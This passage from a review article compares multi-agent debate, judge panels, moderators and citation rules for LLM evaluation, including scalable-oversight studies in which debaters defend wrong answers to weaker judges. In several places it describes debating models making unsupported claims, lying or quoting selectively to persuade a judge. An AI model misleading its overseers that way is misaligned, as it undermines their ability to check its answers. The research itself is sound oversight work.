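Consistency also limits accuracy but doesn't determine it. If swapping the responses changes the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Average accuracy over both orders can therefore be no higher than *c* + (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the consistency rate. This limit is 88.6 percent for R1-Qwen alone and 84.8 percent after a round of debate. Actual accuracy could have been well below either limit, so debate could have raised it despite lowering the limit.

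The result is harder to generalise because the critic was instructed to disagree. It had to look for objections even when the first verdict was sound, so the experiment tested how well a judge withstands an opponent more than whether two judges can reason together. The experiment also had no control in which the judge reconsidered its verdict without a critic, so some verdicts may have changed simply because the judge reconsidered them.

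### Reading several verdicts instead of debating them

A meta-judge reads verdicts that other models reached without debating, then gives its own. Ma and colleagues gave their meta-judge verdicts from two to four models, in random order. When GPT-4o-mini judged after reading the verdicts of all four models, its consistency when the order of the answers was swapped rose from 79.3 to 81.9 percent on MT-Bench and from 79.3 to 85.4 percent on CALM. Three rounds of debate with a copy of itself instead lowered its consistency to 64.8 percent on MT-Bench and 69.2 percent on CALM.

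This is one of the more favourable examples. Across all settings, meta-judges were 1.4 points less consistent than the same models judging alone. That loss is much smaller than the 8 points from a round of debate, but too large to attribute to chance. It came mostly from pools of two verdicts, perhaps because two conflicting verdicts leave no majority. With three or four verdicts, there was no reliable overall difference from a single judge. However, when the prompt claimed a majority, meta-judges that only picked a verdict were 2 to 3 points less consistent at every pool size. A statistical test found no reliable difference between picking a verdict and writing a new one, although the researchers suggest early in the paper that writing one reduces bias more.

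The comparison with debate is uneven because a meta-judge with four verdicts draws on four models and five pieces of writing, while a round of debate uses at most two models and three pieces. The experiment also didn't include a majority vote on the same verdicts, so the meta-judge's own contribution is unknown.

Ma and colleagues also tested a critic that the order of the responses could not influence. They used an older model, Qwen1.5-32B, with PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its prompt so that it treats both responses alike regardless of order. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench was 81.7 percent after one round and 83.1 percent after three, higher than when it judged alone. Llama ended slightly above its single-judge score on MT-Bench but well below it on CALM, at 78.8 percent compared with 82.3.

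The improvement makes sense because a critic that favours the same response in both orders pulls both debates towards the same verdict. This happens even if that response is worse, so this test doesn't measure accuracy either. Adding the PINE model to a meta-judge's pool had little effect. Meta-judges picked its verdict less often than chance, possibly because the newer models wrote more convincing explanations. Debate gave a single critic much more influence over the result, which could make the result better or worse.

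### Checking answers against a reference

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measures how accurately small open models judge whether a student model's answer to a mathematics, science or general reasoning question is correct. The judges could see the reference answer, so their task was closer to marking an exam than to taking one.

Three agents gave separate verdicts. If they disagreed, they criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. The table compares the panel's percentage of correct verdicts with that of its best member judging alone, under the same limit on response length.

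| Panel | Debate | Best member alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3-4B | 87.04 | 87.81 | −0.77 |
| Three Phi-4-mini | 86.92 | 87.61 | −0.69 |
| Three Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.01 | 79.91 | −1.90 |
| Three Qwen3-0.6B | 75.59 | 76.37 | −0.78 |
| Three Llama 3.2 1B | 62.96 | 65.53 | −2.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 84.52 | 87.81 | −3.29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.89 | 85.96 | −2.07 |

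Every panel was less accurate than its best member, and with 64,824 verdicts per panel, chance is an unlikely explanation. The mixed panels fell further below their best member than most of the others did, as one would expect when a good judge has weaker partners. In the panel that scored 84.52 percent, even the second-best member, Qwen3-1.7B, was more accurate alone, at 85.96 percent. Both mixed panels still beat the average of their members by about one percentage point. The one led by Qwen3-4B consisted entirely of Qwen models, so it provides little evidence about mixing models from different companies.

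Laddha and colleagues found that when the three Qwen3-4B agents disagreed at first, wrong arguments from peers persuaded a correct agent to change its verdict in 35 to 40 percent of cases. The panel's overall loss of accuracy was much smaller, at 0.77 points, because agents that agreed from the start never debated, and a correct agent that gave in to two wrong ones left the panel's verdict unchanged. The loss must come from other cases, such as correct majorities that broke up. It is hard to tell how many there were, because the researchers compared the panel with a single judge and not with a vote on the three first verdicts.

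Voting without discussion hardly helped either. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges, and seven of the panels did worse than their best member alone, by up to 0.7 points. The best panel was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, judging alone and answering in a single word. That difference is well within the margin of error. The five judges made mostly the same mistakes, so voting could correct few of them. None of the five took part in the debates, which used models of at most 4 billion parameters.

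### Reviewing scientific papers

Testing small models on exam-style answers is a narrow test. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on peer review, a harder kind of judgement. Eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models then went through the usual stages of peer review, in which authors reply to their reviewers, the reviewers discuss the paper and a senior reviewer called an area chair decides whether to accept it. The study compared the results at each stage with the records of the human reviewers.

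Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as well as other humans' scores did. As a panel, however, the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans, even though the models came from eight different families. Even together, they missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had pointed out.

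Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer to each other but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues found that the models' shared errors persisted through the authors' reply, the discussion and the final decision. They tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

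At the area chair stage, such errors can turn into a wrong consensus. According to Newsroom America, nine models acted as area chairs, and all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8 percent when they read human reviews. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because the conferences had based their decisions on those same human reviews. A conference can also be wrong about a paper, and an AI reviewer may notice a real flaw that every human missed. The results measure how far the models depart from human judgement, which is the best standard available in peer review but an imperfect one.

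*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a position paper that compares human and AI reviews for the ICLR conference, also finds that AI reviewers agree with one another too much. It adds that rewriting a paper with a language model could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. If the members of a panel favor the same features, a rewrite that raises one member's score will probably raise the others' too, and a larger panel would offer little protection.

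Human panels also tend to converge. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an experiment by Pier and colleagues in which panels reviewed grant applications the way the US National Institutes of Health does. After discussion, reviewers on the same panel agreed more with each other, but different panels agreed less. Even a unanimous panel's verdict might therefore have differed from another panel's.

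### Panels that agree better with people

Other researchers have found that panels beat single judges. In ChatEval (Chan and colleagues, 2023), agents with different roles discuss two responses before scoring them. Ma and colleagues took only the judge and critic roles from ChatEval.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) describes a later system, modelled on a courtroom, that gives the agents more specialised jobs. Advocates argue for the response assigned to them, and a judge scores their arguments. Five jurors then read the whole debate without knowing which advocate wrote what. Each juror has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur, and votes without talking to the others. In the version that uses less compute, three advocates per response make their case once, while in the other, a single advocate per response argues over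 several rounds.

All the roles, the single judge and a rerun of ChatEval used GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human preferences on three collections of responses.

| System | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| ChatEval | 78.2 | 75.1 | 76.5 |
| D3, one round | 85.1 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3 | 83.5 | 85.2 |

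These gains are large and appear on all three collections. On MT-Bench, the one-round version used about 3,050 tokens per verdict, compared with 850 for the single judge. The same number of tokens would have been enough for three separate verdicts from a single judge, decided by a vote.

The debate itself may have contributed little. Harrasse and colleagues tested variants of the one-round system on MT-Bench. One juror without a persona was right 72.5 percent of the time, the same as the single judge, which saw no debate. Five jurors without personas reached 81.3 percent, and five with personas reached 85.1 percent. The extra jurors thus account for 8.8 percentage points and the personas for 3.8, which together make up the whole lead over the single judge. Either the lone juror read the advocates' arguments and they didn't improve its accuracy, or it didn't read them and the test doesn't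 isolate their effect.

The gain from adding jurors is surprisingly large. By Condorcet's formula, three independent voters who are each right 72.5 percent of the time would reach 81.5 percent by majority vote, and five would reach 86.8 percent. Without personas, five copies of GPT-4 Turbo therefore performed about as well as three independent voters, and with personas they did better. Kohli's nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to fewer independent voters. Judges may make more random errors on open-ended comparisons than on questions with clear answers, which would give a vote more errors to cancel. Even so, other researchers need to replicate a gain this large before anyone relies on it.

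### Who argues and who decides

The results conflict most on whether debate makes verdicts less sensitive to the order of the responses. On MT-Bench, Harrasse and colleagues found that the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 81.7 percent with one juror to 94.8 percent with five jurors and personas. Ma and colleagues found that debate lowered this share for every pair of models they tested.

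In D3, each response has its own advocates, so both are defended whichever comes first. The critic used by Ma and colleagues argues against whichever response the judge has just preferred. If the judge slightly favours the first response it reads, swapping the order changes which response the critic argues for. The same judge then gives the verdict, after the critic has challenged its preference. In D3, five jurors decide the verdict by vote. They take no position before reading the arguments and never learn how the others voted, so the vote can still cancel some of their errors.

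The panels tested by Laddha and colleagues do not separate arguing from deciding, since the same agents do both and see each other's verdicts. Nor does the study by Wei and colleagues, where reviewers revise their own scores after reading the others'. If the judges are copies of one model, discussion can also strengthen their preference for that model's own answers, as it did among Okawa's judges.

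ChatEval fits this explanation less well, because its agents talk to one another before they decide and still matched human preferences more often than a single judge. But a panel can become more accurate while becoming less consistent. A panel that kept 69.6 percent of its verdicts after a swap could still be right up to 84.8 percent of the time, and ChatEval's best score, 78.2, is below that limit. The rerun also doesn't compare ChatEval with a vote among separate judges, so its lead may come from using several judges rather than from their discussion.

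Whether a panel helps also depends on the task. A judge that has a reference answer gains little from a second judge, and Laddha and colleagues suspect that a simple verdict of right or wrong gives the agents too little to discuss. When judges compare two essays, one may notice a factual error and another a missing argument. Harrasse and colleagues found that personas added 5.7 points on tasks such as writing and role play but only 0.5 on tasks such as coding and mathematics. These figures are rough, since the scores for both groups of tasks are below the system's reported overall score. Personas can also reduce accuracy when there is a right answer. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, telling Phi-4-mini to be strict cut its accuracy from 87.6 to 75.7 percent when it reasoned at length.

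Differences in ability don't fully explain these results. D3 used a much stronger model than the small judges that debated in *SLMJURY*, but the panels studied by Wei and colleagues used even newer and stronger models, and they converged without improving. A more informative test would give the same five jurors the same pairs of responses with and without the advocates' arguments. If the jurors did equally well without the arguments, the tokens used for advocates would be better used for more jurors.

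## What a moderator adds and where it goes wrong

The jurors in D3 give a verdict but do not run the debate. A moderator watches progress, stops the debate and chooses the answer. It can also set the terms of the discussion, such as the agents' goals and the order in which they read one another's answers.

On the shop question, each of these jobs could lead to a wrong verdict even though Agent 2 started with the right answer. If the moderator asks for common ground, Agent 2 may give up B to reach agreement. If the moderator overlooks the decisive multiplication, it may order another round in which the others persuade Agent 2 to abandon the right answer. It may stop the debate before Agents 1 and 3 have checked the multiplication. It may also read all three answers at the right moment and still pick A. Many systems leave some of these jobs to fixed software, but somebody still has to choose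 the instructions and the order.

### Setting the terms

In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) tested a moderator instructed to seek agreement. Two agents running on gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, debated 100 topics from Change My View, an online forum for contested opinions. Both agents were told to be contrarian and persuasive. The moderator was either neutral or a "Consensus Builder". With the Consensus Builder, the agents' final positions were more alike and fewer debates ended with the agents far apart. The agents' stated confidence in their own arguments stayed at about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

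Reza treats the extra agreement as a benefit. But the experiment measured how similar the final statements were, not whether they were correct, and many of the topics have no right answer. When a topic does have a right answer, such a moderator makes agreement less informative, because the agents might have agreed whatever the answer was.

The order in which agents read their peers' answers also affects accuracy. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents answered a question and then debated for one round. Moving the agents with right answers to the end of the order, with the prompts otherwise unchanged, raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 70.4 to 81.8 percent with Qwen2.5-7B and from 87.2 to 90.4 percent with GPT-4o-mini.

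This arrangement requires the answer key, and coming last helps wrong answers too. In a further test on three questions, agents read up to 40 right and 40 wrong answers in different orders, and leaned towards whichever kind they read last.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues used support among the agents as a substitute for the answer key, and had the agent with the most widely supported answer speak last. This raised accuracy on the logic puzzles by 1.6 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 2 points with GPT-4o-mini. The gain was larger with a small reasoning model, from 76.0 to 85.2 percent, but a majority vote without debate scored 86.8. Letting the majority speak last could also add to its advantage in numbers and make a wrong consensus more likely when the majority is wrong. The researchers did not report how often debates that began with a wrong majority ended in a wrong consensus. Shuffling the speaking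 order is a simple precaution, since random and fixed orders were about equally accurate in their tests.

### Training a moderator

Hu and colleagues studied the moderator's other three jobs. In their main experiments, two agents debate for up to five rounds. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the agents' latest answers, then either continues the debate or stops it and gives a final answer. They tested a moderator that relied only on a prompt and one that was also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and shifts towards those that earn more reward.

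For the training, agents debated 500 school mathematics questions from GSM8K and 500 exam questions from MMLU. The researchers split the debates into single rounds, and the moderator wrote eight possible decisions for each. A decision earned one point for the correct format, with half a point for stopping without an answer. It earned another for stopping when at least one agent had the right answer, or for continuing when none did. A right final answer earned a third point. For decisions in the correct format, the totals were:

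| Decision | An agent has the right answer | No agent has it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 | 2 |
| Stop and give the right answer | 3 | 2 |
| Stop and give a wrong answer | 2 | 1 |

The reward encourages the moderator to end the debate once an agent has the right answer, because stopping then gets a higher reward than continuing, even if the moderator picks a wrong answer. The reward does not measure whether another round would have helped, because each training example covers only one round. The answer key was used only in training, and the agents received no training.

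The table shows the percentage of right answers when the agents and the moderator all ran on Llama 3.1 8B. AMC and MATH500 contain competition mathematics, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer.

| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent reasoning step by step | 83.4 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 62.6 |
| Debate, majority vote | 79.0 | 25.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 | 61.8 |
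| Debate, stop at consensus | 81.8 | 22.9 | 27.2 | 69.8 | 64.0 |
| Debate, prompted judge | 80.0 | 25.3 | 33.6 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 79.8 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| Debate, trained moderator | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |

On GSM8K, debate with a prompted judge or an untrained moderator was more than three points less accurate than one agent working alone. Across all five benchmarks, the single agent and both forms of debate each averaged about 53 percent, so prompting a small model to moderate brought no clear gain in accuracy. The single agent used 336 tokens per GSM8K question, while debate used about 9,400 with the prompted judge and about 12,300 with the untrained moderator. Anyone who relies on a prompt alone should first check that the moderator beats a single agent and a vote on similar questions.

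The trained moderator did better, but on GSM8K it beat the single agent by only two questions out of 500 and used ten times as many tokens. Its gains of 4.6 points on both StrategyQA and MMLU were larger. Hu and colleagues did not compare it with a vote over ten separate answers, which would have used about as many tokens. Their majority vote is a weak baseline because two agents cannot outvote each other. With three agents, the trained moderator still led the other debate methods on every benchmark except AMC.

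The MATH500 results need more caution. For Qwen2.5-7B reasoning step by step, Hu and colleagues report a score of 15.4 percent, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues report 67.8 percent. The gap suggests that the first study's scoring software failed to recognise many right answers. If so, part of the trained moderator's gain on MATH500 could come from learning to write answers in the expected form.

### How right answers get lost

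With the untrained moderator, 432 of the 500 GSM8K questions got a right answer from at least one agent before the debate stopped, but the moderator's final answer was wrong on 33 of them. After training, the figures were 431 and 12. On MMLU, the untrained moderator was wrong on 77 of the 385 questions that at least one agent had answered correctly, and the trained one was wrong on 15 of 351. The trained moderator stopped debates earlier, which may be why the agents found the right answer to fewer MMLU questions, but it still gave more right final answers.

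On GSM8K, at least one agent proposed the correct answer to 431 questions. The trained moderator got 12 of these wrong and finished with 419 correct answers, so it got no other questions right. The same is true on all five benchmarks. Training made the moderator better at choosing between the agents' answers, but the moderator never gave a correct answer that neither agent had proposed.

One failure shows how the different jobs interact. Both agents correctly chose "friendship" in a multiple-choice question, but the untrained moderator let them continue. In a later round, one agent argued that none of the options fitted and settled on "luxury" by elimination. The moderator then stopped the debate and chose "luxury". The trained moderator stopped the debate while both agents still had the right answer.

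Stopping well and choosing well seem to depend on each other. When the trained moderator chose the answer after a fixed three rounds, the average across the five benchmarks was 51.9 percent. When it only decided when to stop, and a prompted judge chose the answer, the average was 54.1 percent. When it did both, the average was 57.3 percent.

### When to overrule the majority

A moderator improves on a majority vote only if it can detect when the majority is wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds of debate on 1,754 questions, the agents were split two to one on 686. The lone agent was right in 175 of these cases, or 25.5 percent.

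Overruling a correct majority lowers accuracy by as much as overruling a wrong one raises it, so a moderator should do it only when the lone agent is more likely to be right than the majority. The researchers had GPT-4o read the debates and decide. It overruled the majority 164 times, and the lone agent was right in 70 of these cases (43 percent). That is well above the 25.5 percent baseline, so GPT-4o did detect some signs that a majority was wrong. But the 94 failures outnumbered the 70 successes, and the researchers report that accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points.

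Minority Sentinel replaces this judge with a set of decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model. The trees use 22 features of the debate, including whether the lone agent kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how much support each side received. They overruled the majority only 48 times, and the lone agent was right in 39 of those cases. Accuracy rose by 1.71 points.

Eight of the features were GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning on each side. Without them, the trees still gained 1.43 points, so most of the useful information came from how the agents behaved during the debate. The trees could use this information without being able to judge the arguments.

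The gain is less certain than it looks because the researchers set a separate threshold for overruling the majority on each benchmark, using the same predictions on which they then measured the gain. A single threshold for all the benchmarks, chosen the same way, gave a gain of 1.08 points. Their count may also overstate the losses from both methods, because it includes every case in which the lone agent was wrong, even if the majority was wrong too and overruling it did no harm.

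### Why debaters may tell the judge nothing

Whoever chooses the answer can only work with what the agents write. Chen and colleagues use game theory to ask how informative those messages will be. Suppose a judge has already read both agents' first answers and has some view of the odds that the first answer is right rather than the second. The agents, A and B, then each send a message. For an ideal judge,

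log odds after debate = log odds before + *l*_A + *l*_B,

where *l* measures how strongly a message favours one answer:

*l* = log [P(message | first answer is right) / P(message | second answer is right)].

If an agent would write the same message whichever answer was right, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the judge learns nothing from it. This can happen in competitive debate because an agent's reward depends only on the verdict. On the shop question, the agent defending A gains from claiming that the percentages cancel, even if they don't.

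Economists call such messages cheap talk, because agents give up nothing by sending them and nothing forces them to be true. A judge who expects uninformative messages will ignore them, and agents whose messages are ignored have no reason to make them informative. Neither side can then gain by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst equilibrium an ideal judge is exactly as accurate as it would be without a debate.

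Competitive debate may still work in some cases despite this result, because other equilibria may be informative. The result also doesn't explain why debate could make verdicts worse, since an ideal judge can always ignore the messages. Debate can make verdicts worse only if the judge believes claims it should have discounted.

In a consensus-seeking debate, both agents gain from agreeing. Chen and colleagues model the discussion as a filter that keeps only what both agents accept. The filter cannot add information to the messages it receives, and it makes verdicts less accurate whenever it discards disagreements that would have corrected the judge's decision. If Agent 2 drops its multiplication to reach agreement, the judge never sees the one calculation that shows A is wrong.

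Their alternative is a collaborative debate, in which an agent's payoff is the amount of new information its message gives about the right answer. Each agent still defends an assigned answer, but is prompted to supply what the other agent missed, apply the same tests to both answers, accept valid points and name a possible weakness in its own case. It also has to quote evidence that software can check. The agents debate only if their first answers differ, and the judge reads the whole exchange.

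In theory, this protocol performs better than the other two, but partly because of how Chen and colleagues set up the comparison. They assess competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two kinds by their best. They also assume that collaborative agents aim to inform the judge, but prompting agents to do so doesn't guarantee that they will. The case for the protocol therefore depends on the experiments.

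### Looking for errors

Chen and colleagues tested all three kinds of debate on their error-finding task, which consists of 420 GPT-4 responses. The table gives average F2 scores for pairs of models. The first model in each pair also served as the judge in the competitive and collaborative debates.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
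| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

The researchers report that competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model working alone for four of the six pairs, but by the scores in their table, the losses were 18 to 57 points for five pairs. When they repeated the experiment ten times with four of the pairs, the average losses were 10 to 38 points.

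These losses are hard to interpret because F2 gives more weight to finding mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. About 62 percent of the responses contained a mistake, so a program that flagged every response would score about 89, more than any method in the table. In a competitive debate, one agent always argues that the response is sound, which may make the judge less likely to flag it. That would lower the F2 score even if the judge were just as good at telling sound responses from faulty ones.

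The published scores are precise enough to recover the underlying counts. The table below gives those counts for GPT-4o-mini, alone and paired with DeepSeek-R1, on one of the three tasks. That task contained 87 faulty responses and 53 sound ones.

| Method | Faulty responses found | Sound responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 68 | 39 |
| Competitive debate | 10 | 10 |
| Collaborative debate | 63 | 28 |

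After competitive debate, the judge flagged only 20 responses, and half of those contained no mistake. Picking responses at random would have done better, so the debate made the judge worse at identifying mistakes as well as more cautious. Collaborative debate had a lower F2 score on this task than GPT-4o-mini alone (71.8 compared with 74.7), although it found almost as many mistakes and raised 11 fewer false alarms.

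Competitive debate's score also depended heavily on which model judged it. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama as the agents, it scored 56.4 when GPT-4o-mini judged and 80.2 when Llama did, while collaborative debate scored about 86 with either judge. In the original comparison, competitive agents debated every response, even when they agreed from the start, so one of them sometimes had to defend an answer that neither had chosen. Competitive debate improved when it was limited to disagreements, as collaborative debate was, but it still scored lower than collaborative debate for every pair of agents.

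The advantage of collaboration over ordinary consensus-seeking was much smaller, between 0.6 and 2.6 points over the ten repeated runs. Collaborative debate beat the better single model by 2.6 and 2.1 points when the two agents had similar ability, but fell 1.5 points short of it when GPT-4o-mini worked with the weaker Mistral model. The gains over a single model do not seem to come from extra computing alone, because collaborative debate also beat repeated answers from one model when both used the same number of tokens.

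The agents also needed different base models. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 on its own. When it debated a copy of itself, with GPT-4o-mini also as the judge, the collaborative version scored 80.9 and the competitive version 61.2.

### When the debaters know more than the judge

Earlier research on supervising AI systems was more favourable to competitive debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two agents a science fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. Each agent defended one answer to a judge who had not read the story. The agents could support their claims with quotations that software checked against the text.

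| Judge | Without help | After hearing one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The adviser argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half, so it is a weak comparison. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5 percent, so debate closed more than half the gap between a judge that knew nothing of the story and one that could read all of it.

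The experiment also let some human judges question the agents after each round, as a moderator might. These judges were no more accurate than those who only read the finished debate. When human judges were wrong, the most common problem was that the agent with the right answer had argued weakly, often because it had chosen poor quotations.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters and several models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser throughout. When only the debaters could read the source text, debate also beat the judge's unaided answer, except with the weakest judge. However, letting the judge read the text worked better than any debate.

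When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the advantage mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and the weak Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged copies of itself, the arrangement closest to an ordinary debate among agents that share a base model.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the stronger model itself preferred the wrong answer. When it was the only adviser, it usually persuaded the judge. When another agent argued against it, the judge rejected the wrong answer much more often, but also rejected right answers somewhat more often. Competitive debate may therefore be a useful safeguard for someone who would otherwise have to trust a single, more capable model.

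These findings fit the theory of cheap talk better than they first appear to. An agent defending the wrong answer cannot produce a verified quotation that is not in the story, so the truth limits which quotations it can use. The judge also cannot look up the story. In the error-finding experiments, by contrast, everyone had the same material, and the competitive debaters had plenty of room to make unsupported claims.

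*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested when debate helps a judge, using code and logic tasks that a program could check. One agent proposed a solution and another criticised it. The judge did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate had no effect in two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at this and the judge checked far less once the critic had joined. A single critique without replies provided most of the benefit and took less computation.

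The best kind of debate may also depend on the judge's ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared competitive debate with a format in which the agents settle their disagreement step by step. The collaborative format was 6.3 percent better for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse for stronger ones. The paper's suggested explanation is that strong judges can learn from a clash of arguments that only confuses weaker ones. These results came from one pair of debating models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and a second pair showed no significant difference in judge ability.

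Newer judges do not always benefit either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges corrected their views through debate, but the models' results were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9. Neither change is strong evidence by itself, because this many experiments would produce a few differences of this size by chance.

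### A coordinator that divides the work

In some systems, a central agent runs the discussion and also splits the task into parts, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of coordinating agents while keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites this line of research as finding error amplification factors of 17.2 for agents that work without communicating and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator.

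Uncoordinated agents could make 17 times as many errors as a single agent only if the single agent failed on fewer than 6 percent of tasks, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* defines a second factor, which measures the extra computing that coordination failures cause. The figures may well refer to that factor, in which case we can infer little from them about how often the final answer was wrong.

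A coordinator might help by correcting errors in individual parts of a task. Suppose a task has five parts, each with a 10 percent chance of error, and the result is right only if every part is. Without checks, the task fails 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), about four times as often as a single part. If a coordinator corrects three quarters of the errors, each part has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, and the task fails 12 percent of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* proves a general version of this result for independent errors.

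Debating agents usually all answer the same question, so their errors do not add up in this way. A moderator can still look for contradictions between their answers, as a coordinator would between parts of a task. But if all three agents say that the shop's price is unchanged, their answers do not contradict each other, and the moderator would have to do the multiplication itself to find the error.

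## Requiring citations and quotations

A moderator needs something from outside the debate to find a mistake that all the agents share. A citation rule is meant to provide this. A claim counts only if the agent points to something others can check, such as a sentence in a document or a program they can run. The evidence for a claim should then matter more than the number of agents that repeat it.

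Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the study by Khan and colleagues, proposes such a rule in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He would train debaters to win, which gives them a reason to make things up, so he would also require them to back factual claims with evidence that a human judge can check, such as a link to a scientific paper or working code. The judge would favour an answer strongly only if the evidence was fully satisfactory, and otherwise stay at 50–50, even if one side had argued much better. Bowman accepts that many debates would then end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts reached are right. In a trial with people in all the roles, judges reached an accuracy of about 84 percent, but they were still confidently wrong on 6 or 7 percent of the questions.

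For the shop question, the best evidence is a calculation. Agent 2 could attach a line of code that multiplies 1.2 by 0.8, and anyone could run it. Citations matter more for facts that nobody can work out from the question.

### Checking a citation

Suppose the agents must say what year a bridge opened, and the right answer is 1934. One agent answers 1931 and quotes a web page as its source. The page may not exist, it may not contain the quoted words, or the words may not support the answer, as with "Work on the bridge began in 1931".

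A program can check whether a cited page exists and whether it contains the quoted words. But a search for the exact words can reject an otherwise accurate quotation because of a changed comma, and it can accept a misleading one. For example, a model could quote "the bridge opened in 1931" from the sentence "It is a myth that the bridge opened in 1931", and the quotation would pass.

Checking whether the words support the claim takes judgement, so a person or a language model has to do it. A model built on the same base model as the agents may misread the sentence in the same way they did. Even a perfect check of all three points would not show whether the cited page is right.

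### When the judge cannot see the source

In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, software labelled a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly and as unverified otherwise. The researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations, which were its only direct view of the story.

Khan and colleagues tested the tool with GPT-4 Turbo as both debaters and the judge. The agents could only write arguments in one version, could only quote in another, and could do both in the standard version. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, and the same was true when a single adviser replaced the debate. Their explanation is that an agent defending the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotations. They still kept the arguments in their main experiments because that format is more natural for people.

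This is good evidence that quotations help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of checking them, because the version without the tool had no quotations. A version with unchecked quotations would have shown how much the labels contributed. Model judges also sometimes accepted quotations labelled as unverified, despite their instructions.

Debaters can choose poor quotations even when the quotations are genuine. Khan and colleagues examined debates that human judges got wrong and attributed 67 percent of the errors at least partly to poor quotations by the debater with the right answer. That debater often missed a sentence that would have settled the question. In 26 percent of these debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A citation rule therefore disadvantages right answers that no single passage proves.

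Accurate quotations can also mislead by omission. When human judges heard only one adviser and chose wrongly, 74 percent of their errors came from failing to get the key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. An opponent in a competitive debate has an incentive to supply the omitted evidence, but no agent has that role in a consensus-seeking debate, so a selective quotation is more likely to go unanswered.

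### When everyone has the same text

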